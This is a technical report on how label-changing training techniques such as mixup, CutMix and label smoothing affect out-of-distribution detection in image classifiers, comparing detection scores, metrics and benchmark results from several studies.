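# How mixup, label smoothing and other training augmentations affect the detection of out-of-distribution inputs

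## Detecting unfamiliar inputs, and the training techniques in question

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that are unlike a machine-learning model's training data while the model is in use. For an image classifier, which sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such an input is usually a picture of something not on the list. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier should reject the picture, but without a detector it labels it as some dish. The same mistake in a driving or medical system can injure people, so the usual remedy is to pass the doubtful input to a human.

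Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing are techniques for training image classifiers. Each replaces the single correct label of a training image with a blend of labels. Practitioners use them because they raise accuracy on familiar images, but classifiers trained this way are often worse at flagging unfamiliar ones. How much worse depends on the technique and on which numbers inside the network the detector uses.

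### From picture to prediction

A standard classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, by far the larger, turns an image $x$ into a vector $f$, the features. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer network common in this research, the vector has 2,048 entries. The second part is a single linear layer with a weight matrix $W$ and a bias vector $b$, which computes one raw number per class, the logit:

$$v = Wf + b$$

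With $K$ classes there are $K$ logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{v_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{v_j}}$$

The prediction is the class with the largest probability. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and car, and the classifier produces the logits 5, 2 and 1 for a photograph. The exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. The probabilities are therefore 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the classifier predicts "cat".

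The softmax formula has no output for "none of these". The probabilities always sum to one, so a classifier of ten animals divides 100% among those ten even when the picture shows a teapot. At least one class gets $1/K$ or more, and the split is rarely even. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute the uneven split to the exponential, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities, so that a lead of 3 in the logits makes a class about 20 times as probable. When they fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted digit received an average probability of 91%.

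Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Suppose an unfamiliar picture has the logits 2, −1 and −2, each 3 lower than in the cat photograph. The differences between the logits are the same, so the probabilities are again 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Anyone who looks only at the probabilities therefore cannot tell the two pictures apart.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, call an input in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the classifier's classes and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it belongs to none. For a classifier of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, pictures of apples and mountains are both OOD. They also give a definition in terms of probability, which they say earlier work lacked. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if some regions hold nearly all of its probability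 and practically none of the training distribution's. By this definition, car pictures labelled "car" are OOD for a dataset of animals, which contains no such pairs of image and label.

An image can also differ from the training data while still belonging to one of the training classes. Researchers call this covariate shift, to distinguish it from semantic shift, where the image belongs to a new class. The standard example of covariate shift is a blurred photograph of a dog. If the classifier has a dog class, the photograph is still ID, and the classifier should accept it and answer "dog". In this report, OOD detection means detecting semantic shift.

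Papers confuse this task with several similar ones. One-class anomaly detection uses a single definition of normal and doesn't sort normal inputs into classes. Yang and colleagues give the example of a "not-hotdog detector", which treats every hotdog as normal, whether French or American, and treats steaks, cats and dogs as anomalies. Anomaly detection also covers surface defects that don't involve a new class, such as a scratch on a machine part of the right kind.

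Open-set recognition is much closer to OOD detection. In it, the classifier must sort the known classes correctly and detect unknown ones, and Yang and colleagues regard the two problems as the same for classifiers. Zhang and colleagues think they differ mostly in how researchers build their tests. Open-set papers tend to split one dataset, for example by treating six CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other four as unknown, whereas OOD papers add images from other datasets. The later survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) still groups the two together. It separates outlier detection because those methods have all the observations at the start, with no division into training and test data.

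Selective classification rejects probable mistakes on familiar inputs. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, describe it with two quantities: coverage, the share of inputs that the system accepts, and risk, the error rate among those it accepts. If a system accepts 80 of 100 pictures and misclassifies 4 of the 80, coverage is 80% and risk is 5%. If a cat-and-dog classifier mistakes a dim photograph of a cat for a dog, selective classification should reject the photograph because the answer is wrong, but OOD detection should accept it because cat is one of the classifier's classes. OOD detection must reject a photograph of a fox, which belongs to neither class.

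A model can do well on one of the two tasks and poorly on the other, even when both use the same score. Xia and colleagues found that scores designed for OOD detection do poorly at selective classification, and Xiong, Xu and Yao, in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, warn that poor detection of errors does not imply poor separation of ID from OOD inputs. Evidence that a training technique harms performance on one task therefore only weakly suggests that it harms performance on the other.

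A calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when it assigns 80% to its answer. Calibration therefore depends on the absolute values of the probabilities, averaged over many inputs, while detection and selective classification depend only on how the scores rank the inputs. In an example adapted from Xia and colleagues, the true probability that each prediction is correct is raised to the power of 1,000. The ranking stays the same, so selective classification is unaffected, but 0.99 becomes about 0.00004, and the scores are no longer calibrated.

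### Detection scores

A detector computes one number for each input, the detection score $S(x)$, and compares it with a threshold $\tau$. It accepts the input as ID if $S(x) \ge \tau$ and flags it as OOD otherwise. High scores therefore indicate familiar inputs, though some papers, including *OpenOOD v1.5*, use the opposite sign. Most of the scores below are "post-hoc", meaning they can be applied to a trained model without retraining it.

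The oldest of them in this field is the maximum softmax probability,

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k ,$$

which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in the paper that, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), also gave OOD detection its name. The argument for it is modest. A probability of 91% for pure noise is absurd as a statement of confidence, but real digits get even higher values on the whole, and a detector needs only the order.

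The max logit score skips the softmax:

$$S_{\text{max logit}}(x) = \max_k v_k$$

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) reported in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that this simple change beat earlier detectors in all the large-scale tasks they tried, which had high-resolution images and hundreds of classes.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use all the logits at once. Borrowing a term from physics, they define an energy that is low for familiar inputs, and the detector takes its negative:

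$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{v_k}$$

With the temperature parameter set to 1, the largest term dominates the sum, so the energy score stays close to the max logit. The score is never below the max logit and exceeds it by at most $\log K$, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. Whatever lowers the max logit will usually lower the energy score too.

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula ties the three scores together:

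$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = S_{\text{max logit}}(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

The cat photograph has a max logit of 5 and an energy score of 5.07, and the unfamiliar picture has 2 and 2.07. Both scores are 3 higher for the cat, but the softmax probability is the same for both pictures because it depends on the difference between the max logit and the energy score, which is −0.07 in each case. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a CIFAR-10 classifier. A CIFAR-10 image received a softmax probability of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number received 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

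Familiar inputs usually get a higher maximum logit than unfamiliar ones, but this is largely an empirical regularity. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of the training data, which would mean higher logits. However, the training loss depends only on the differences between an image's logits, so it does not directly require a higher overall level for familiar images. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the pattern more exactly. It reports that the average logit is often similar for ID and OOD inputs, but that ID inputs have a more pronounced peak, while OOD inputs have flatter logits, with higher values for the classes that are not predicted. Some classes also get large logits on nearly every image, regardless of its content, so *TriScore* (2026), which still builds on the energy score, first subtracts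 the average logit of each class.

Nearest-neighbour distance ignores the logits altogether. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every feature vector to length one, $z = f/\lVert f \rVert$, and measures how far the test image lies from the $k$-th closest training image:

$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

The minus sign gives inputs near the training data a high score. Once all vectors have length one, the distance between them depends only on their angle (two vectors 60 degrees apart are at distance 1), so the score doesn't depend on how strongly the features respond. An older feature score, the Mahalanobis distance, fits a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. The nearest-neighbour method doesn't assume that the features are Gaussian, which they may not be, but it needs more memory because the detector has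 to store the features of the training images.

A further family of scores combines logits with features, or alters the features before the last layer computes the logits:

- **NNGuide** multiplies the energy score of an input by a guidance term, the average over its nearest training images of their energy scores weighted by the cosine similarity of their features to its own.
- **ViM** adds to the logits a further quantity, based on the part of the feature vector that the training features do not account for.
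- **ReAct** cuts off unusually large feature values at a ceiling.
- **ASH** removes a large portion of the feature values and simplifies the rest.
- **SCALE** rescales the features, and like ReAct and ASH it usually feeds an energy score.
- **DICE** leaves the features alone and makes the final layer sparse by dropping many of its weights.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares 21 detection scores and classifies all six as hybrid methods. Its other four groups are scores that use only outputs, only features, earlier layers of the network, or gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights. The classification is useful because a training technique may disturb the logits but leave the features nearly intact, and how much detection suffers then depends on the score used.

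### Measuring a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If 99 inputs in 100 are ID, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate but detects no OOD inputs. Researchers therefore report two other metrics. In an invented example to illustrate them, five ID images score 9, 8, 7, 6 and 3, and four OOD images score 7.5, 5, 2 and 1.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Five ID images and four OOD images make 20 pairs. The ID images with scores 9 and 8 each outscore all four OOD images, those with 7 and 6 each outscore three, and the one with 3 outscores two. The ID image therefore scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 80%. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%.

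FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the ID inputs, so lower is better. With only five ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold must drop to 3. The detector then accepts two of the four OOD images, those with scores of 7.5 and 5, so FPR95 is 50%.

The ID image that scored 3 affects FPR95 much more than AUROC, because FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring ID inputs and AUROC depends on all of them. If that image had scored 5.5, AUROC would rise from 80% to 85%, but FPR95 would fall by half, to 25%, since the threshold could then be 5.5. In practice, one metric can even improve while the other worsens. When Liu and colleagues replaced the softmax probability with the energy score on a CIFAR-10 classifier and tested it on images of house numbers, FPR95 improved from 48.49% to 35.59%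 while AUROC worsened from 91.89% to 90.96%.

Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so adding 10 to every score or doubling them all changes neither measure. A training technique that only lowered every logit by the same amount would therefore not harm detection by max logit.

Papers disagree about which group counts as "positive", and FPR95 changes with the convention. Liu and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so the threshold must flag 95% of the OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged. In the example, flagging all four OOD images means flagging every image that scores up to 7.5. That includes the ID images with scores of 7, 6 and 3, so FPR95 is 60% instead of 50%. AUROC is the same under both conventions, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, so it is safer to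 compare across papers.

Neither measure accounts for how common OOD inputs are in use, so a detector with a respectable AUROC on a test set can still raise many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 pictures are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 50% at its usual threshold catches five of them but also flags about 50 familiar pictures, so only about one alarm in eleven is correct.

The digit classifier's maximum softmax probability averaged 91% on random noise, but it still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%. On printed letters in various typefaces, which look more like handwritten digits than noise does, the average was 92% and the AUROC fell to 85%.

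### The OpenOOD benchmark

A detector's score depends heavily on which out-of-distribution (OOD) images it has to reject. For years, each paper chose its own. Zhang and colleagues surveyed the test settings of more than 100 papers and found no consistent pattern. Some researchers had even tuned their methods' settings on the OOD test images. *OpenOOD v1.5* standardizes the datasets and the procedure, and much of the evidence on training techniques uses it. It divides the OOD images into near-OOD, which closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD, which plainly differ from them.

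| ID dataset | Near-OOD datasets | Far-OOD datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. ImageNet-1K has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 keeps 200 of those classes so that experiments need less computation. The test sets include MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), Places365 (scenes) and iNaturalist (plants and animals). SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 other categories in the full ImageNet collection, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-picked images.

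For the CIFAR datasets, near-OOD and far-OOD images are separated by content. Near-OOD images show specific objects, as the training images do, while far-OOD images show digits, textures or scenes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures and 1,305 Places365 pictures because their content overlapped with the known classes. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for such a rule, so they sorted its OOD datasets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. Near-OOD is therefore harder than far-OOD on ImageNet partly because the datasets were sorted by difficulty, and the gap between them is a weaker indication of resemblance to the training images than the names imply.

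The procedure is uniform. For the CIFAR datasets and ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues train ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and repeat each training run three times. For ImageNet-1K they test post-hoc scores on finished models from torchvision, a public library of image models. Scores with adjustable settings get separate validation images, whose OOD classes do not recur in the test. With plain training, in which every image keeps its single correct label, five scores gave the following AUROC values in percent:

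| Detection score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Max logit | 87.52 | 91.10 | 76.46 | 89.57 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.64 | 92.96 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 78.17 | 95.74 |

No score is best on every benchmark. ASH is the best of the five on ImageNet-1K and the worst by a wide margin on CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour score shows almost the reverse pattern on near-OOD images. Max logit and energy differ by less than a point in every column, as their formulas suggest they should.

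*OpenOOD v1.5* also includes a harder test, "full-spectrum" detection, which adds corrupted, restyled and resampled pictures of known classes to the ID data. A good detector should accept these pictures, but most methods flag them as OOD, so their near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K drops by more than 10 points.

### Training with blended labels

A classifier learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, compares the predicted probabilities $p$ with a target $y$ that has one entry per class:

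$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log p_k$$

In standard training the target is "one-hot", with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A soft target spreads the probability over several classes, and the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match that spread.

Label smoothing leaves the image as it is and mixes the one-hot target with a uniform one. With smoothing strength $\alpha$,

$$y_k^{\text{smooth}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

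With 10 classes and a strength of 0.1, the correct class gets 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 and each of the nine others gets 0.01. With ImageNet's thousand classes, the same strength gives 0.9001 and 0.0001. The formula follows Xia and colleagues. Xiong and colleagues write the uniform part as a vector of ones, which would make the targets in the ten-class example add up to 1.9, so they evidently omitted a factor of $1/K$.

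Mixup blends two training images, pixel by pixel, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$x^{\text{mix}} = (1-\lambda)\,x + \lambda\,x_1, \qquad y^{\text{mix}} = (1-\lambda)\,y + \lambda\,y_1$$

The training program draws the coefficient $\lambda$ at random, typically from a Beta distribution. If $\lambda = 0.3$, a photograph of a cat with weight 0.7 is blended with a photograph of a dog with weight 0.3, and the target is 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. The loss becomes $-0.7 \log p_{\text{cat}} - 0.3 \log p_{\text{dog}}$, which is lowest when the classifier gives cat a probability of 0.7 and dog 0.3. If both images are of cats, the target stays one-hot.

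CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. Let the mask $M$ be 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside, and let $\lambda$ be the share of the picture that the rectangle covers. Then, with $\odot$ for multiplication pixel by pixel,

$$x^{\text{cut}} = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot x_1, \qquad y^{\text{cut}} = (1-\lambda)\,y + \lambda\,y_1$$

In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch of about 123 by 123 covers 30% of the area. If the patch comes from the dog photograph and the rest from the cat photograph, the target is again 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. The weights depend only on area, so a patch of bare lawn from the dog photograph still counts as 0.3 dog.

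A training recipe is the full set of augmentations, loss, schedule and regularisation used to train a model, and it can combine several of these techniques. For example, smoothing the 70/30 target with strength 0.1 and ten classes gives 0.64 for cat, 0.28 for dog and 0.01 for each of the other eight classes.

All three are label-changing augmentations. Label smoothing is not strictly an augmentation, since it adds no new images, but Xiong and colleagues group it with mixup because both act on the label. Label-preserving augmentations alter the image and keep its one-hot target. Random erasing blanks out a random part of the picture, typically in one training image out of ten. TrivialAugment picks a single transformation, such as changing the brightness or reducing the number of colours, and applies it at a random strength. AugMix is the easiest to confuse with mixup because it also averages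 images, but it combines a photograph with altered copies of itself, so the label stays the same.

Practitioners adopted the label-changing techniques mainly to improve accuracy. Xia and colleagues note that label smoothing is simple, works well, and is so common on ImageNet that researchers sometimes use it without mentioning it in their papers. It also appeals to people who care about calibration, because classifiers tend to be more confident than they are accurate, and softer targets lower their confidence. Training on mixed images tends to make a classifier more robust to noise and other corruption in photographs.

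Although these techniques are popular, it is hard to tell how much accuracy each one adds. In the ImageNet-200 experiments of Xiong and colleagues, adding mixup to a plain training recipe raised accuracy from 86.37% to 86.87%. Torchvision's second generation of models improved much more, with ResNet-50 rising from 76.18% to 80.92% on ImageNet-1K, but the newer recipe combines mixup and label smoothing with random erasing, TrivialAugment, longer training and other changes. The same upgrade lowered AUROC by about ten points when the max logit score was used to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

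## How much detection each technique costs

Torchvision's second ResNet-50 is nearly five points more accurate than the first but much worse at detecting out-of-distribution images. Xiong and colleagues scored both models by max logit and found that AUROC, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD images, fell from 83.02% to 72.84%. The 12% decrease they report is relative; the drop is 10.2 percentage points. FPR95 rose from 53% to 85%. The result was puzzling because earlier studies had found that more accurate classifiers tend to be better detectors.

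Four other torchvision networks come in an older and a newer version, and they show the same pattern. The AUROC values are again averages of near-OOD and far-OOD, by max logit:

| Network | Accuracy, older | Accuracy, newer | AUROC, older | AUROC, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 71.91 | 72.22 | 80.35 | 77.32 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.18 | 80.92 | 83.02 | 72.84 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.64 | 81.22 | 83.93 | 75.67 |
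| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.50 | 81.64 | 83.86 | 67.44 |
| RegNet | 80.44 | 82.96 | 83.36 | 75.27 |

In all five pairs, the newer version loses more on far-OOD images, which ought to be easier to detect, than on near-OOD ones. ResNet-50 loses 13.1 points on far-OOD images and 7.3 on near-OOD ones, while MobileNetV2 loses 7.9 on far-OOD images and gains 1.9 on near-OOD ones. Xiong and colleagues extend the claim to two transformers, Swin-T and ViT-B-16, but they tested only versions trained with the newer recipe, so they had no older versions for comparison.

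Comparing the two releases doesn't reveal which change is responsible, because the newer recipe makes several at once. Besides label smoothing, mixup and the two label-preserving augmentations, it includes CutMix, trains for longer (600 epochs for ResNet-50), exempts the normalisation layers from weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and keeps a running average of the weights.

### One technique at a time

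Xiong and colleagues separated the effects of these changes by training ResNet-18 with a plain recipe and adding one technique at a time. They used 100 epochs and three runs, as in OpenOOD v1.5, except when testing longer training. The table gives their results by max logit, with AUROC averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD as before. "Mild mixup" is mixup at the low strength torchvision uses, and a dash means they did not report the technique separately.

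| Added to the plain recipe | ImageNet-200 accuracy | ImageNet-200 AUROC | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.37 | 87.01 | 89.31 | 80.36 |
| Label smoothing | 86.87 | 84.00 | 84.09 | 79.40 |
| Mild mixup | 87.11 | 86.48 | – | – |
| CutMix | 86.30 | 82.45 | – | – |
| Mild mixup and CutMix | 86.86 | 85.09 | 86.64 | 75.13 |
| Random erasing | 86.54 | 86.76 | 90.23 | 81.64 |
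| TrivialAugment | 87.04 | 86.79 | 93.72 | 82.42 |
| Full newer recipe | 88.08 | 81.96 | 89.14 | 75.42 |

On ImageNet-200, CutMix lowers the detection score by 4.6 points and label smoothing lowers it by 3.0. Random erasing and TrivialAugment each lower it by about a quarter of a point, which is too little to count as an effect. The plain model in the table comes with OpenOOD v1.5 and scores 87.01. When Xiong and colleagues retrained it with the same recipe, they got 86.64, a difference of 0.37 points. Judging by that difference, the losses from CutMix and label smoothing are real, but the half-point loss from mild mixup is doubtful.

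CutMix has a particularly poor trade-off here because it did not raise accuracy at all, which may be partly because training was short. *CutMix* (2019), which introduced the technique, reported an accuracy gain of about two points on CIFAR-100 with a much larger network. Chun, Oh and colleagues (2019) trained the same kind of network for 300 epochs in *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*.

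Label smoothing lowers detection by 3.0 points, and Mixup and CutMix together lower it by 1.9, but using all three lowers it by 3.7, less than the sum of 4.9. Mixup and CutMix together also do less harm than CutMix alone, presumably because each batch of training images gets only one of the two, so fewer batches contain pasted patches.

None of the other training changes lowers AUROC when added by itself. AUROC is 87.02 with longer training, 87.21 with the changed weight decay, and 87.79 with averaged weights. Longer training does seem to lower AUROC when combined with soft targets. The newer recipe scores 82.78 after 100 epochs and 81.96 after 200, whereas the plain recipe does equally well after either. This may partly explain why the released ResNet-50 lost ten points and the ResNet-18 only five, but the two models also differ in size and number of classes, and no experiment varied these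 factors separately.

On the CIFAR datasets, the order of the techniques changes. Label smoothing lowers detection by 5.2 points on CIFAR-10 but only 1.0 on CIFAR-100, while mixup with CutMix lowers it by 2.7 and 5.2. The loss from label smoothing on CIFAR-10 looks much worse by FPR95, the share of OOD images a detector misses when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images. FPR95 rises from 61% to 94% on near-OOD images and from 42% to 85% on far-OOD ones.

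TrivialAugment, by contrast, raises AUROC by 4.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, this gain roughly offsets the loss caused by the soft targets, so the full newer recipe ends within 0.2 points of the plain one. Testing only the full recipe on CIFAR-10 would therefore not have revealed that loss.

Readers who look up these figures will find some rows mislabeled. The main paper's comparison of ways to fix mixup on ImageNet-200 labels the results for label smoothing (an AUROC of 84.00 and an accuracy of 86.87%) as those of a mixup model, and the detailed version in the supplement repeats the mistake. The mixup model, which also uses CutMix, has an AUROC of 85.09 and an accuracy of 86.86%.

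For CIFAR-10, two supplementary tables report the same two sets of results but swap which technique each set belongs to. The assignment used above is more likely to be correct because a third table agrees with it and because it gives mixup the larger accuracy gain, as on CIFAR-100. If the other table were right, mixup would harm detection more than the other technique on both CIFAR datasets. Both techniques lower AUROC in either case.

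### Stronger mixing and stronger smoothing

Mixup and CutMix draw the blending coefficient from a symmetric Beta distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ sets the strength. At $\alpha = 0.2$ most draws lie close to 0 or 1, so one image dominates. At 1 all values are equally likely, and at 10 most draws lie near one half. The weaker image has an average weight of about 10%, 25% and 41% respectively. On ImageNet-200 Xiong and colleagues found:

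| $\alpha$ | Mixup AUROC | Mixup accuracy | CutMix AUROC | CutMix accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86.48 | 87.11 | 83.93 | 86.68 |
| 1 | 84.70 | 86.27 | 82.45 | 86.30 |
| 10 | 81.82 | 82.04 | 81.58 | 85.89 |

Stronger mixing harms detection more with both mixup and CutMix. Mixup did much less harm than CutMix in the single-technique experiment, partly because torchvision uses mixup at strength 0.2 and CutMix at strength 1. At equal strength, the gap between them shrinks from 4.0 points to 2.3. CutMix still does more harm at the two lower strengths in the table. At the highest strength, the two harm detection about equally, but mixup also lowers accuracy by four points.

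The results for label smoothing are less regular:

| Smoothing strength | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.01 | 86.37 |
| 0.10 | 84.00 | 86.87 |
| 0.25 | 84.54 | 86.45 |
| 0.50 | 84.72 | 86.51 |
| 0.95 | 81.30 | 75.30 |

Xiong and colleagues summarise this as larger coefficients causing larger losses, but AUROC falls by three points at 0.10 and then rises slightly between 0.10 and 0.50. It drops further at 0.95, a setting too extreme for anyone to choose in practice. With 200 classes, the correct class then has a target of 0.055 and every other class 0.005, and the classifier itself gets much worse.

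*Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that label smoothing worsened detection at every strength tested, and that stronger smoothing worsened it more. In the ImageNet-200 experiment, smoothing also harmed detection at the usual strength of 0.1, but the two studies' results differ at higher strengths. The ImageNet-200 experiment included no strength between 0 and 0.1, so it cannot show whether very light smoothing would be safe on that dataset.

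### The same models with other detection scores

Most of the loss disappears if the detector ignores the logits. Xiong and colleagues applied several scores to the same ImageNet-200 models:

| Detection score | Plain | Label smoothing | Mild mixup and CutMix | Random erasing | TrivialAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max logit | 87.01 | 84.00 | 85.09 | 86.76 | 86.79 |
| Energy | 86.68 | 82.15 | 84.06 | 86.43 | 86.44 |
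| ViM | 86.98 | 83.31 | 84.52 | 86.56 | 86.53 |
| NNGuide | 87.83 | 71.48 | 78.43 | 86.44 | 86.68 |
| Nearest neighbour | 86.54 | 86.26 | 85.58 | 85.78 | 85.75 |

NNGuide is the best of the five on the plain model, but it loses 16 points on the smoothed one, which makes it by far the worst there. It multiplies two terms that both contain energy scores, so a disturbance in the logits may affect the result twice. With the nearest-neighbour score, label smoothing reduces detection by only 0.3 points, less than random erasing does. The largest loss, 1.4 points, comes from CutMix used on its own. On CIFAR-10, mixup with CutMix raises the nearest-neighbour AUROC from 91.80 to 92.96.

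*Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026), from another group, reports a similar split in an appendix. Mixup lowered AUROC by 3.6 points with the maximum softmax probability, 15.3 with the energy score and 21.0 with ODIN, which softens the softmax and slightly perturbs the image before taking the top probability. Mixup raised AUROC by 2.5 points with the nearest-neighbour score and by 6.4 with the paper's own score, though the last result should count for less because it comes from the people proposing that score.

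*Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) combines label smoothing with a nearest-neighbour detector and reports that smoothing usually helped at every layer of the network. Those experiments used Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CelebA (faces). The benefit does not appear to be general, because Xiong and colleagues found small losses with the nearest-neighbour score on all three of their datasets. Those losses were 1.3 points or less, however, and in both studies a nearest-neighbour detector remained largely usable with label smoothing.

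### Early results that point the other way

In 2019 the evidence seemed to favour mixup. In *On Mixup Training*, published that year, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues trained VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on STL-10, which has ten classes with only 500 labelled training images each. Mixup raised AUROC from 80.57% to 83.28% when they used the maximum softmax probability to detect images from ImageNet classes absent from the training data. For random noise with the same mean and variance as the training images, AUROC rose from 73.28% to 95.93%. They concluded that mixup suits applications that need a reliable measure of a model's uncertainty.

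Thulasidasan and colleagues tested one network and one training set, and acknowledged that limit. In their table, temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same constant, lowered AUROC on the ImageNet pictures from 80.57% to 56.2%. They explain that scaling reduces confidence on familiar and unfamiliar pictures alike. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and scaling changes their order much less than their size (with two classes, it cannot change the order at all). Their explanation therefore doesn't easily account for a fall almost to chance, so the modest gain for mixup in the same column deserves some caution.

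*CutMix* reports results that conflict with both Thulasidasan's and Xiong's. The experiment used a PyramidNet-200 (26.8 million parameters) trained on CIFAR-100, with maximum softmax probability as the score. Averaged over seven OOD datasets, AUROC rose from 87.3% to 94.4% with CutMix, but fell to 49.3% with mixup and to 68.7% with Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image much as random erasing does.

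Two of the seven datasets are pure noise, and they account for much of the average. The others are Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, a collection of scenes, each in a cropped and a resized version, and iSUN, another collection of scenes. Grouping the results by type of picture gives these mean AUROC values:

| Training | All seven | Cropped (two) | Resized and iSUN (three) | Noise (two) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
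| Plain | 87.3 | 87.7 | 85.2 | 90.0 |
| Mixup | 49.3 | 74.0 | 57.6 | 12.1 |
| Cutout | 68.7 | 85.7 | 83.2 | 30.0 |
| CutMix | 94.4 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 99.8 |

Noise images are a poor test because a network tends to respond to all of them similarly. On uniform noise, the plain model had an AUROC of 89.2%, yet it rejected none of the noise images at the threshold that keeps 95% of the familiar CIFAR-100 images. All the noise images therefore scored above the lowest 5% of familiar images, but on average above only 11% of them, so their scores lay in a narrow band. A small shift in that band can change the result greatly. With mixup, AUROC on uniform noise was 0.8%, meaning that noise almost always scored as more familiar than real CIFAR-100 images.

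Without the two noise sets, the averages are 86.2 for plain training, 64.1 for mixup, 84.2 for Cutout and 92.3 for CutMix. The noise sets therefore account for nearly all of the drop from Cutout, but less than half of the drop from mixup. Mixup is still 22 points below plain training, and CutMix is still 6 points above it.

How the images are prepared also matters. Mixup lowers detection by about 14 points on the cropped images and 28 on the resized images and iSUN, while CutMix raises it by about 4 and 8. The cropped and resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN come from the same collections, so much of the difference must come from how the researchers shrank the images rather than from what the images show. OpenOOD v1.5 has neither the noise sets nor these paired versions.

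Chun and colleagues tested label smoothing with the same kind of network and seven datasets. They reported detection error, the error rate at the best threshold for each method. Label smoothing reduced this error in six of eight comparisons. For example, it fell from 18.05% to 17.59% with the plain recipe and from 39.09% to 28.56% with mixup. With CutMix, the error rose from 10.95% to 13.56%.

This is probably not independent support for the CutMix results. The same six people wrote both papers, and the error rates without smoothing are, within rounding, 100% minus the detection accuracies in *CutMix*, so the two sets of figures most likely come from the same trained models.

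Chun and colleagues also combined each technique with ShakeDrop, which adds random noise to the signals between layers. CutMix's detection error rose from 10.95% to 19.82%, worse than the plain recipe, while mixup's fell from 39.09% to 22.92%, so the gap between the two shrank from 28 percentage points to 3. If CutMix itself made networks good at detection, adding a further regulariser should not have removed the whole gain. Neither paper gives the spread across repeated runs for these detection results, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

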